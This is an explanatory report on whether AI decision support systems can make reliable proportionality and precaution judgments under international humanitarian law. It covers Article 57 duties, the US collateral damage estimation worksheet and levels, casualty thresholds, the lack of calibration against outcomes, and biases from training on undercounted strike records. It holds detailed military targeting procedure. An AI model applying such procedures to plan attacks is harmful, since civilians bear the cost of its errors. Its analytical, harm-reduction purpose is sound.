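# Can machine planners make reliable proportionality and precaution judgments in targeting?

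## What the law requires before an attack, and what a machine planner does

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. Before an attack, it requires the people planning it to make sure the target is lawful, do what they can to spare civilians, and call the attack off if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Commanders, intelligence analysts and legal advisers do this work, and armed forces now pass parts of it to software. A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data and recommends actions to a person who decides. A machine planner is a decision support system that proposes targets, estimates harm, or drafts and ranks plans of attack. Some recent ones run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions and write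 documents.

### The duties, in order

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The treaty covers wars between states. Customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as binding, contains parallel rules, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that these also apply in civil wars.

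The first requirement is distinction. Under Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against the military side. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school that troops occupied on Monday may be only a school again by Thursday, so its label in a database can become out of date within days. In case of doubt, a person is presumed to be a civilian (Article 50), and a house, school or place of worship is presumed to be in civilian use.

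Proportionality applies once the target has passed those tests. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm (civilian death, injury or damage) that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Aiming an attack at civilians is unlawful whatever the expected advantage.

Precautions are the subject of Article 57, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) breaks into seven components. In plain words, an attacker must:

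1. take constant care to spare civilians throughout its operations;
2. do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and has no special protection;
3. choose means and methods of attack that avoid incidental harm, or at least minimise it;
4. refrain from any attack expected to cause excessive harm;
5. cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or is specially protected, or that the harm would be excessive;
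6. give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
7. where several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least.

Defenders have duties too, such as keeping military objectives out of crowded areas, but Article 57 still binds the attacker if a defender ignores those duties.

Precautions and proportionality overlap, since one of the seven components repeats the proportionality rule, but they are separate requirements. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, states that an attacker must take steps to minimise civilian harm whether or not the expected harm is excessive. Suppose a staff expects a daytime strike to kill three civilians, and the target is important enough to make that proportionate. If waiting until night would reduce the expected deaths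 to zero without any military disadvantage, the daytime strike is still unlawful. A machine planner that reports only "not excessive" therefore omits a good part of the required legal assessment.

### The words that carry the judgment

The law compares "expected" harm with "anticipated" advantage, so both are forecasts. Planners compare deaths they can foresee with a gain they hope for, and either may not happen.

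The Protocol does not define *excessive* or provide a numerical standard for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The judgment depends on both, so the same expected death toll can be excessive in one attack and not in another. Suppose two attacks are each expected to kill five civilians. One would destroy a truck that the enemy can replace by evening, and the other would disable a headquarters directing an assault due within hours. The first is very likely excessive, but the second may well not be.

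The phrase *concrete and direct* excludes gains that are vague, speculative or remote, such as the hope that bombing will eventually wear down morale. It doesn't specify how much of a military operation to consider when measuring the advantage. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared, as several other states have, that it measures advantage from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. A person or program therefore has to decide what counts as "the attack" before judging proportionality.

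The same British declaration defines *feasible* as practicable or practically possible, taking account of all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. What is feasible therefore depends on the resources a force has. A unit with a drone overhead can look again before it fires, which may be impossible for a unit without one. Machine planners may raise the standard, because a check that no staff had time for becomes practicable if software can search a thousand images for signs of children in a minute. Danger to the attacker's own troops also affects what is feasible. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts, discussing one scenario, held that preserving one's own forces should be considered when judging feasibility and should not count as military advantage.

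*Constant care* is an obligation of conduct, meaning it concerns how a force behaves, as explained in *Principle of precautions* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. It applies throughout planning and execution, so a check at nine in the morning does not satisfy it for a strike at noon. It generally requires more care as the risk to civilians rises.

### What a reasonable commander knew

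The law judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The outcome alone does not make an attack lawful or unlawful. The usual wording of this test comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

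So if a staff watches a site for hours and expects two civilian deaths, the attack can be lawful even if a bus pulls in seconds before impact and twenty civilians die. An attack expected to kill twenty civilians for a trivial gain is unlawful even if the building turns out to be empty.

Because the test requires a "reasonable" judgment, sincerity alone is not an excuse. When some of the information comes from a machine, the test presumably also covers how the commander relies on it. If a commander knows, or could easily have learned, that a system mislabels one vehicle in ten, it is hard to see how treating its labels as certain would be reasonable.

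### Where the United States stands

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is bound by customary law rather than by the treaty. In the customary-law study *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) set out constant care and feasible precautions in nearly the same words as the Protocol. In its Law of War Manual, the official guidance for its personnel, the Pentagon accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as law, but it disagrees with many other states on details. For example, it interprets "military objective" broadly enough to include some objects that only sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil that funds it.

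The Pentagon has moved towards the Protocol on cases of doubt. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that a July 2023 revision of the manual rewrote the section on assessing information and added one on feasible precautions to verify targets. The manual now recognises a legal duty to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. A commentary, *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), calls this a reversal and a mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters alike.

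Another passage of the revised manual, more important for software, requires commanders to decide in good faith that a target is military and lets them rely on information "obtained from other persons or means". That wording easily covers a machine's output. The Lieber Institute commentary *2023 DoD Manual Revision* calls the drafting awkward, arguing that international law requires the decision-maker to consider all relevant and reasonably available information. In practice, the manual's wording could let a commander rely on an on-screen summary without also considering relevant, reasonably available drone footage that the summary left out.

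Written rules also need people to apply them. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about "stupid rules of engagement", the directives that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. In *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch cited the remark and charged that over the course of a year Hegseth had weakened the military posts and mechanisms meant to secure compliance with the law.

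### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise this work as a targeting cycle. Doctrines divide it differently. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes six phases, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four. The steps below follow this cycle. In practice they overlap and staff return to earlier ones, and in an urgent case one small team may complete most of them in minutes.

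| Step | Who does it | Main legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The commander and senior staff decide what the operation must achieve | Constant care |
| Target | Intelligence analysts find and vet candidates and check them against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals | Distinction and verification |
| Choice of means | Targeting specialists match a method of attack to the target and forecast the incidental harm | Feasible precautions |
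| Approval | A commander with sufficient authority decides, with a legal adviser at hand | Proportionality |
| Strike | Aircrew, gunners or operators carry out the attack and watch for changes | Cancelling or suspending |
| Assessment | Analysts compare the result with the plan | Constant care in the attacks that follow |

The person who approves the attack sees information that other people have assembled. Blanchard and Bruun similarly argue that although force is used at the strike, the decision to use it can originate in any earlier phase of the targeting cycle. A machine can therefore greatly influence the decision to attack even if it never controls a weapon.

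### What machine planners do now

Blanchard and Bruun sort the output of decision support systems into descriptions of what is there, predictions of what will happen, and recommendations about what to do. A single system may produce one kind or all three.

Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that machine support for the objective step was still mostly an aspiration, although software for wargames may indirectly influence the goals that commanders set. Machines already help find targets. Image-recognition programs pick out vehicles and buildings in satellite and drone pictures, and other programs combine those detections with intercepted signals and written intelligence reports. Some systems also nominate targets. One method compares data on a person's daily movements and contacts with data on people already under suspicion, and flags a close match. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled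 Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, studied reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 and argue that such systems have become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They think the common description of these systems as mere aids understates their influence.

When planners choose the means of attack, software can help estimate incidental harm and map the power and water networks around a target, and some commentators expect civilians to benefit. Blanchard and Bruun cite a US company that advertised a language-model chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and IHL, to help users choose a munition. Other programs compare courses of action for the commander who must approve one. During the strike, software tracks the target or alerts operators when a wanted person reaches a given place, and afterwards it helps assess the damage. According to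 Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the war in Iran shows that AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone aims and fires a weapon.

A language model that drafts a plan can confabulate, or hallucinate, which means it produces specific, plausible statements that nothing in its data supports. A reader's ability to guard against this depends partly on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true.

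### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can pick its own targets and engage them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A decision support system does not engage targets, so if it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake will attack unless something stops it.

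In practice, the boundary is less clear. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself, so changing the mode moves it from one category to the other. The phrase "specific groups" is also ambiguous. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval still allows the swarm to find and attack the tanks one by one.

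Different rules apply to the two kinds of system, at least in the United States. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. But the directive covers only weapon systems, and a program that only writes target lists would seem to fall outside it. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions fit. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on June 5, 2026 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*), with a deadline of early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

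The categories reflect a disagreement about what the Protocol requires. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On one reading, it prescribes an analysis, and a machine could satisfy it by performing that analysis as well as a person does. Dorsey holds that people remain responsible for compliance and must make the judgment themselves. Dorsey warns that software reduces proportionality to a calculation and displaces the ethical and legal reasoning the rule depends on.

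How much that disagreement matters depends on which task the machine is doing, and "reliable" means something different for each. Forecasts of harm can be compared with what happened, though the dead may be hard to count, and a long enough record will show how good the forecasts were. Some precautions are simple checks, such as whether a hospital is on the no-strike list or whether the latest image is a week old, while others require the planner to find an alternative that nobody has given it. A machine's judgment of whether harm is excessive can only be compared with human judgment, because counting the dead afterwards won't show whether it was right.

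## How a collateral damage estimate is made and how accurate it is

A collateral damage estimate is a military's forecast, made by a set procedure, of the incidental harm a planned strike would cause. It looks like the easiest part of the work before an attack to hand to a machine, because analysts already produce it from maps, tables and multiplication. Software has helped them for years. According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, a 2019 US Air Force document stated that the armed forces had made one program, DCiDE, mandatory for this work. Trained analysts carry out the method, and the software works from what they enter. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told the newspaper that the method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program.

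The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, set out the US method in an instruction titled *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. The 2009 and 2015 versions are public. A 2021 version also exists, so current practice may differ in places.

### The no-strike list

Work on a collateral damage estimate begins before anyone chooses a target, with a no-strike list. Each regional US command keeps one for the protected places in its area, such as hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship and historic sites. Intelligence agencies, other government departments and allies nominate sites, the command's analysts verify them, and the regional commander approves the list. Each entry needs a name, a code for the site's function and precise coordinates, and should ideally include an outline of the building.

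A place on the list can lose its protection. If fighters store weapons in a school, it can become a lawful target, and the commander may then approve an attack. A hospital keeps its protection until the attacker has given a warning and the enemy has ignored it. Some clinics and schools may also be missing from the list. When commands have to set priorities, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell them to cover the national capital first, then regional capitals, then other cities in order of size, with places of under 20,000 people last. A village clinic is therefore more likely to be missing than a big city hospital.

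Analysts have to make up for such gaps by searching recent images for sites missing from the list. Both versions of the instruction normally require those images to be no more than 90 days old, but allow up to 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. A three-month-old image can't show a displaced family that has since moved into an empty house.

### Five levels

Once a staff has a target, it must answer five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are any civilians or protected places close enough for the weapon to harm them? Could a different weapon, or a different use of the same one, spare them and still achieve the intended effect on the target? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide? The first four questions call for evidence and calculation, while the fifth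 includes the proportionality judgment, which the procedure leaves to the commander.

Analysts work through these questions in up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target, using a radius from a reference table, and look inside it for civilians, civilian buildings or other civilian objects. If they find none, the result is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise, the result is "high" and they go on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon shrink the hazard area.

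| Level | What it adds | What a low result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Confirms the target's identity and the authority to attack it, then searches the widest hazard area | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | Considers guided weapons only | Guided weapons |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Considers one particular weapon and how it detonates | That weapon, or one with a smaller hazard area |
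| 4. Refined analysis | Considers how sturdy the nearby buildings are | That weapon, with further restrictions on its use |
| 5. Casualty analysis | Estimates how many civilians the strike would kill or injure | A strike at the times when the estimate is within the casualty threshold |

A low result still leaves some risk. At Levels 1 to 3, the radius marks the distance beyond which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, the test is instead a 1% limit on structural damage to buildings from blast. This test is based on the assumption that civilians are indoors and that collapsing walls and debris would cause most of the harm.

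Some targets go to Level 5 regardless of what else analysts find. These include dual-use sites, which serve both soldiers and civilians (as a power station might), targets that could release toxic substances, and places where the enemy is using civilians as human shields against their will. In a dual-use building, analysts count everyone inside as a civilian unless they have intelligence to the contrary.

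The result also determines who may approve the strike. If the result is low at any of Levels 1 to 4, the decision stays with the commander who holds authority under the operation's rules of engagement. At Level 5, in the 2015 version, the staff compares the casualty estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is no higher than the threshold, the same commander can usually decide. If it is higher, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated it. Some strikes with low estimates also go to them, for instance because of the likely political consequences.

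France uses nearly the same procedure. CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a manual from the French forces' joint doctrine centre, sets out five levels and describes them as fully interoperable with American and NATO practice. The higher the level, the more senior the officer who must approve the strike. The French Defence Staff sets the acceptable risk to civilians for each theatre, such as 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and analysts hold that risk constant from Level 1 to Level 4. "Low" in one French operation could therefore mean a hundred times the risk of "low" in another, and anyone pooling estimates from several wars would need to account for the difference. At Level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and the person who approves the strike must accept that it will cause collateral damage.

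### From floor space to casualties

The Level 5 estimate comes from a one-page worksheet. For each building that the hazard area touches, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The affected floor area is the product of the building's length, width, number of floors, and the fraction of the building inside the hazard area. Analysts judge that fraction by eye or with software and round it to the nearest 5%.

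The number of people comes from a table of population densities that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces for each country or region. For each kind of building, such as a village house, school, restaurant or warehouse, the table gives standard maximum densities for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If analysts have watched the specific building and know who comes and goes, or if a commander on the ground has a better figure, they use that information instead for as long as they can keep it current.

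The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area who are likely to become casualties, meaning killed or injured. US analysts may choose only 1.0 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is and whether the people are indoors. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the buildings, adds any human shields and any casualties that specialists expect from toxic releases or flooding, and rounds up to a whole number.

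In an invented example, fighters run a weapons workshop beside an apartment block, and no civilians work in the workshop. The block has 20,000 square feet of floor space, and half of it, 10,000 square feet, lies within the hazard area. At night the block holds 60 residents, or three per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is 0.4, which is also invented and which the US method would not allow. The night estimate is 10 × 3 × 0.4, or 12 casualties. By day, when most residents are at work or school, the block holds 20, or one per 1,000 square feet, and the estimate falls to 10 × 1 × 0.4, or 4.

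| | Residents | Within the hazard area | Casualty factor | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 60 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Day | 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |

With the real US factors, the night estimate would be 8 if only the outer part of the hazard area reached the block, and 30 if any of the block lay in the inner part. A shift of a few metres on the map can therefore nearly quadruple the estimate. The estimate also depends on an accurate count of residents. If 30 displaced relatives have moved in unnoticed, the night figure should be 18, but the worksheet still shows 12.

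The worksheet gives one number for each time of day, with no range. That number is easy to mistake for a precise "casualty count", although the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against ever presenting it as one and require analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

### What the number leaves out

The 2015 instruction lists its own limits, and several of them would matter a good deal at the workshop:

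- Passers-by do not count unless analysts can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. The Joint Chiefs mention cars on the road and people walking down the street. French analysts face the same limit when civilians appear unexpectedly.
- Secondary explosions do not count, because nobody can consistently predict them. The estimate of 12 covers the attacker's weapon alone, although the target is a building full of explosives.
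- Analysts assume that the weapon works as designed and arrives as planned.
- They also assume that the target is what the staff thinks it is. An analyst must stop if nobody has positively identified it, but identifying it is someone else's job.

The last assumption may be the most important. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs report that most collateral damage incidents, according to feedback from operations, result from misidentifying the target. If the "workshop" is really a bakery, the estimate omits the people inside, and a better density table or casualty factor won't correct that. Even a machine that did the calculation perfectly would therefore not prevent misidentification, the most common cause of these incidents.

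The formula has no term for the long-term effects of lost services, such as the deaths of patients after a strike cuts a hospital's electricity, although the list of exclusions doesn't mention them. Specialists separately assess toxic clouds, floods and other health hazards. A civilian power line counts as a protected object, but if planners can't keep the weapon's effects away from it and nothing else civilian is nearby, the result is still "low" at Level 5, because the formula doesn't count the people who depend on the line. CICDE gives the example of a power plant that supplies a hospital and asks for a particular effort to estimate such consequences, but its five levels contain no step for doing so.

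Many attacks have no full estimate. The method is not compulsory for tank guns, machine guns and many of the guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target, and it does not limit a commander's right of self-defence. When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the method that can increase the risk.

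Other features push the estimate up. The hazard radii include a margin for error and the tables round them up, the densities are maximums, and analysts treat people in dual-use buildings as civilians by default. The Joint Chiefs therefore describe the method as conservative. Determining whether these margins outweigh the omissions requires empirical evidence beyond the instruction itself.

### Casualty thresholds

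A casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. In US usage it was called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The threshold does not determine whether the harm would be excessive.

Suppose the threshold for the workshop is 5. The night estimate of 12 exceeds it and the day estimate of 4 does not, so the analyst records a low result with the restriction "day attack only". With a threshold of 3, both estimates exceed it and the case goes to a higher commander. With a threshold of 15, the local commander could approve a night strike without asking anyone, and a program that only compared the estimate with the threshold would not show that waiting until morning would cut the expected casualties by two-thirds.

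Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran Predator drone operations in 2001, traced the practice for Defense Daily to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. By his account, a drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four other people were nearby. The crew thought the four were bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away. A few months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a general with a limit of six who saw four people could go ahead without an argument. If he is right, the threshold began as a way to speed up strikes, and any benefit to civilians was at best a by-product.

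The limit varied with the war and the target. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Gersten also recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. During much of the Obama administration, the limit for most targets was zero, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. Getting a higher limit was not always difficult. Gersten described waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a limit of 15, and said that Austin always left the decision to the officer asking.

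The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had found such values neither effective nor useful. Critics have faulted the value as either too strict or too permissive. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the US military, said in PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* that he knew of strikes that went ahead despite the knowledge that they would cause civilian casualties, because the expected number was below the set value.

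Others regretted the change. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, saw strong evidence that a lower value meant less harm to civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that a threshold at least forces commanders to discuss what is acceptable before a campaign begins. Neither claim depends on the estimates being accurate, because even a crude number can make people stop and think, and a low one can show them what senior officers want.

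It is less clear what replaced the threshold. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who advises the Dutch group PAX, told the paper that it was "civilian harm mitigation", by which he meant a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating them and learning from the results. That was his reading, not the Pentagon's, and such a programme doesn't by itself set the point at which a strike needs a more senior decision. A 2022 Pentagon strategy adopted some of the same ideas, including real-time mapping of where civilians are, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*).

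A machine planner built on the 2015 text would therefore apply a test that the Pentagon has since withdrawn. The version that removed the cut-off value is classified, so outsiders can't easily check what a newer system applies instead.

### How close the estimates come

It should be simple to check the estimates' accuracy by comparing what analysts expected with what happened in a few hundred strikes. In 2010 a civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, which Lewis helped write, called for real-world data to validate the method. Eight years later, in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, Lewis and a co-author wrote that the process, "as rigorous as it is, has never been calibrated with real world data". In early 2021 Lewis told Defense Daily that little had changed, and blamed a lack of money and of anyone responsible for the work. The Pentagon had released nothing on whether DCiDE reduced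 civilian casualties, and when asked how well the program worked, Lewis said, "we don't really have an answer".

Calibration here means checking whether strikes with an estimate of four casualties really cause about four on average. A single strike can't show this, because an estimate of four for the daytime attack on the workshop may have been sound even if the attack injures nobody or nine people. Across 50 such strikes, though, the total should be about 200. If it is 300, the method underestimates casualties by a third. If it is 100, commanders have been holding back strikes for fear of harm that would not have happened. Lewis told the military that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act.

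Checking only the strikes with a casualty estimate would miss some of the method's errors. Most of the method is designed to reach a rating of "low" before anyone counts residents, so when that rating is wrong, there is no casualty estimate to compare with the actual harm. Lewis described a systematic problem of this kind, in which strikes on buildings cause civilian casualties that nobody anticipated when approving them. Lewis also mentioned observed differences between predicted and actual harm, but gave the newspaper no rate or average.

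One well-documented strike shows how large the gap can be. On March 17, 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in West Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers who were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres. The officer who approved the strike did not know that more than 100 civilians were inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The staff thought civilians were unlikely to be there, and because the threat was immediate, they didn't make even an informal estimate just before the strike. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, killing the building's occupants. The US military later put the death toll at 105.

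The Mosul strike involved two of the method's known gaps, since nobody knew who was in the building and no estimate would have included the explosives. The military's investigator concluded that the approving officer would have refused the strike if aware of the civilians. John Emery, a scholar who has written on military estimates of civilian deaths, called the strike negligent because the planners had assumed away a risk that was obvious in a crowded city. On either view, the failure was mostly in the inputs. A faster calculation would have helped only if it had prompted someone to ask how old the information about the building was.

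The case can't show how often such failures happen. The law professor McNeal defended the method in *Guest Post*, arguing that outside commentators misunderstood US practice and overlooked the rigorous steps the military takes to avoid civilian casualties. Lewis agrees that the process is rigorous. But analysts can follow every step carefully and still produce an inaccurate forecast, for example if their census data are old. Garlasco recalled using historical census figures when choosing targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and was sure they were very old.

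The Pentagon replied that the statistics Lewis wants are generally impractical. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it would be hard to isolate the effect of one tool, because civilian casualties depend on the enemy's conduct, the circumstances of each operation and many different efforts to reduce harm. Lewis strongly disagreed, and seems to be right on the narrower point of calibration. It would indeed be hard to measure how many casualties a tool prevents, because that requires a guess about what would have happened without it, but checking calibration requires only the forecast and the outcome. An enemy who hides civilians in a cellar will make the forecast less accurate, which is a reason to record the error and look for a pattern in it.

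The better objection to Lewis is that the outcomes are so poorly known.

### Counting the casualties afterwards

After a strike, analysts usually start with aerial video and images, and first check whether the weapon destroyed the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define collateral damage assessment as a separate task, in which analysts judge how much incidental harm the strike did. If survivors, journalists or aid groups report civilian casualties, the military may open an investigation. In the most thorough investigations, people visit the site to examine the damage and speak to witnesses.

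Each stage can miss people. A camera overhead can show a collapsed roof but not the family under it. Nor will the video show a death from wounds in a hospital a week later. According to a summary in Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, Lewis gave three reasons why US counts are much lower than those of non-governmental organisations: irregular fighters are hard to tell from civilians, forces misidentify people as a result, and the US assesses damage from the air and not on the ground.

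Misidentification can distort both the estimate and the post-strike report used to check it. If analysts mistake a civilian for a fighter before the strike, they may well record a dead fighter after it. The estimate and the report then both show zero civilian casualties, so the forecast appears correct. Correcting the error usually requires someone outside the military, such as a relative or a local reporter, to provide evidence that the military will accept.

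Ground investigations would catch more of these errors. According to Garlasco, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan carried them out until 2015, but nobody has compared expected deaths with actual deaths since they stopped. Garlasco investigated airstrikes in dangerous areas for the United Nations and saw no reason why the Pentagon couldn't do the same, but Austin stressed how hard it is to establish casualty numbers without many troops on the ground. Investigating every strike may not be feasible, but investigating a random sample would be enough to estimate how far the usual counts fall short.

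Recent figures have the same weakness. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026), but the count left out everyone killed in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) found that the military had not accounted for dozens of that year's victims.

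### Training or scoring a machine on past estimates

A developer could train a machine planner on thousands of old worksheets to produce the estimates that analysts would have produced, which is useful for speed and consistency. If it agreed with the analysts 98% of the time, that would show it can follow their procedure. The 98% would not measure how accurately it predicts harm, because it would also have learned to ignore passers-by and secondary explosions, and to rely on a density table that may be years out of date.

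When a target has several neighbouring buildings, the Joint Chiefs' instruction lets analysts base the hazard area on the nearest one, the weakest one, or each one separately. Two competent analysts can therefore reach different estimates for the same strike, so agreement with analysts is an imprecise standard. The instruction requires analysts to record their assumptions in the target's file, and a training set that kept only the final numbers would omit the assumptions that explain the difference.

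Scoring the machine against recorded outcomes instead would favor models that underestimate harm, because the records undercount casualties. Suppose that 100 similar strikes cause 600 casualties, an average of six, but assessments from the air find only 300. A model that predicts three casualties per strike will match the recorded average, while a better model that predicts six will appear to overestimate the harm by a factor of two. A developer who tunes the system to these data will make it less accurate.

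The records are also selective, because they contain outcomes only for strikes as they were finally carried out. If the staff sees the estimate of 12 and moves the attack on the workshop to the daytime, nobody learns whether 12 was right. Strikes with the highest estimates are the most likely to be changed or dropped, so there is the least data on cases where a wrong estimate would do the most damage. Investigations are selective too, because they tend to follow allegations, and an allegation requires a survivor who can make it.

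These problems call for better records, but Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had scrapped a records database, cut its civilian-protection staff, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the staff's work.

Parts of the estimate can be tested without better casualty counts. The arithmetic is easy to check. Forecasts of how many people are in a building can be tested without a strike. For example, a program can predict how many residents are in 200 apartment blocks at noon and at two in the morning, and observers can count them. Garlasco described work with a US university on using combined mobile phone data to show when people are in an area. Such data could supply both the forecasts and a check on them, at least where most people carry phones. The casualty factor is harder to test, because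 only investigations on the ground can show what share of the people in a damaged building a strike killed or injured. A program could also pass all these tests and still give a wrong estimate, such as 12 for the apartment block, because the building recorded as a workshop next door is really a bakery.

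## Precautions: which checks a machine can make

If a staff has mistaken a bakery for a weapons workshop, the duty to take precautions requires it to look at the target again. How much a machine could help depends on what usually causes civilian harm, which armed forces have sometimes misjudged.

### What goes wrong

Larry Lewis, who wants militaries to check their estimates against real outcomes, works at CNA, a US research organisation that has studied civilian harm since the early years of the Iraq war. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents from wars that included Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm between 2006 and 2008, but the number of incidents kept rising. In about half the cases, troops had attacked civilians they mistook for the enemy, but the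 forces had assumed that the victims were near real military targets.

Sometimes a person's appearance or behaviour misled the troops. In other cases they applied correct information to the wrong people, for example by losing track of a fighter's car and following a family's instead. Attacks on real targets also harmed civilians. In most cases that CNA reviewed, nobody expected civilian casualties when deciding to attack. Civilians were inside a building that looked empty, had arrived after the staff made its estimate, or moved into view just before impact.

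Most of these incidents happened because someone missed or misread something. The case for machines is that software can watch a whole scene for hours without getting tired or looking only at the target. CNA (2024) lists four recurring failures: poor communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, biased or false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce harm. Software could most directly help with the second, by improving understanding of where civilians are.

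The duties in Article 57 differ in what a staff needs to know and in whether anyone can later establish the right answer.

| Duty | What the staff needs to know | Can anyone establish the right answer later? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Who or what is there, and what makes it military | Often for buildings, less often for people |
| Choose means and timing | When civilians are nearby, and what each option would do | Partly, because nobody sees the results of the options not used |
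| Choose the less dangerous target | The military advantage and civilian risk of each target | Rarely, because "similar advantage" is a judgment |
| Warn | Whether people will receive the warning, understand it and be able to act | Mostly, by asking them and seeing who left |
| Cancel or suspend | What has changed since approval | Usually, if a good recording exists |

### Verifying the target

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides verification into stages, and an error at any of them can lead to an attack on civilians. Legal qualification means deciding which people or objects the force may lawfully attack, such as the fighters of a particular armed group. Classification means deciding whether a given person is one of those fighters. Identification and location mean establishing that the person now entering a house is the one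 on the target list.

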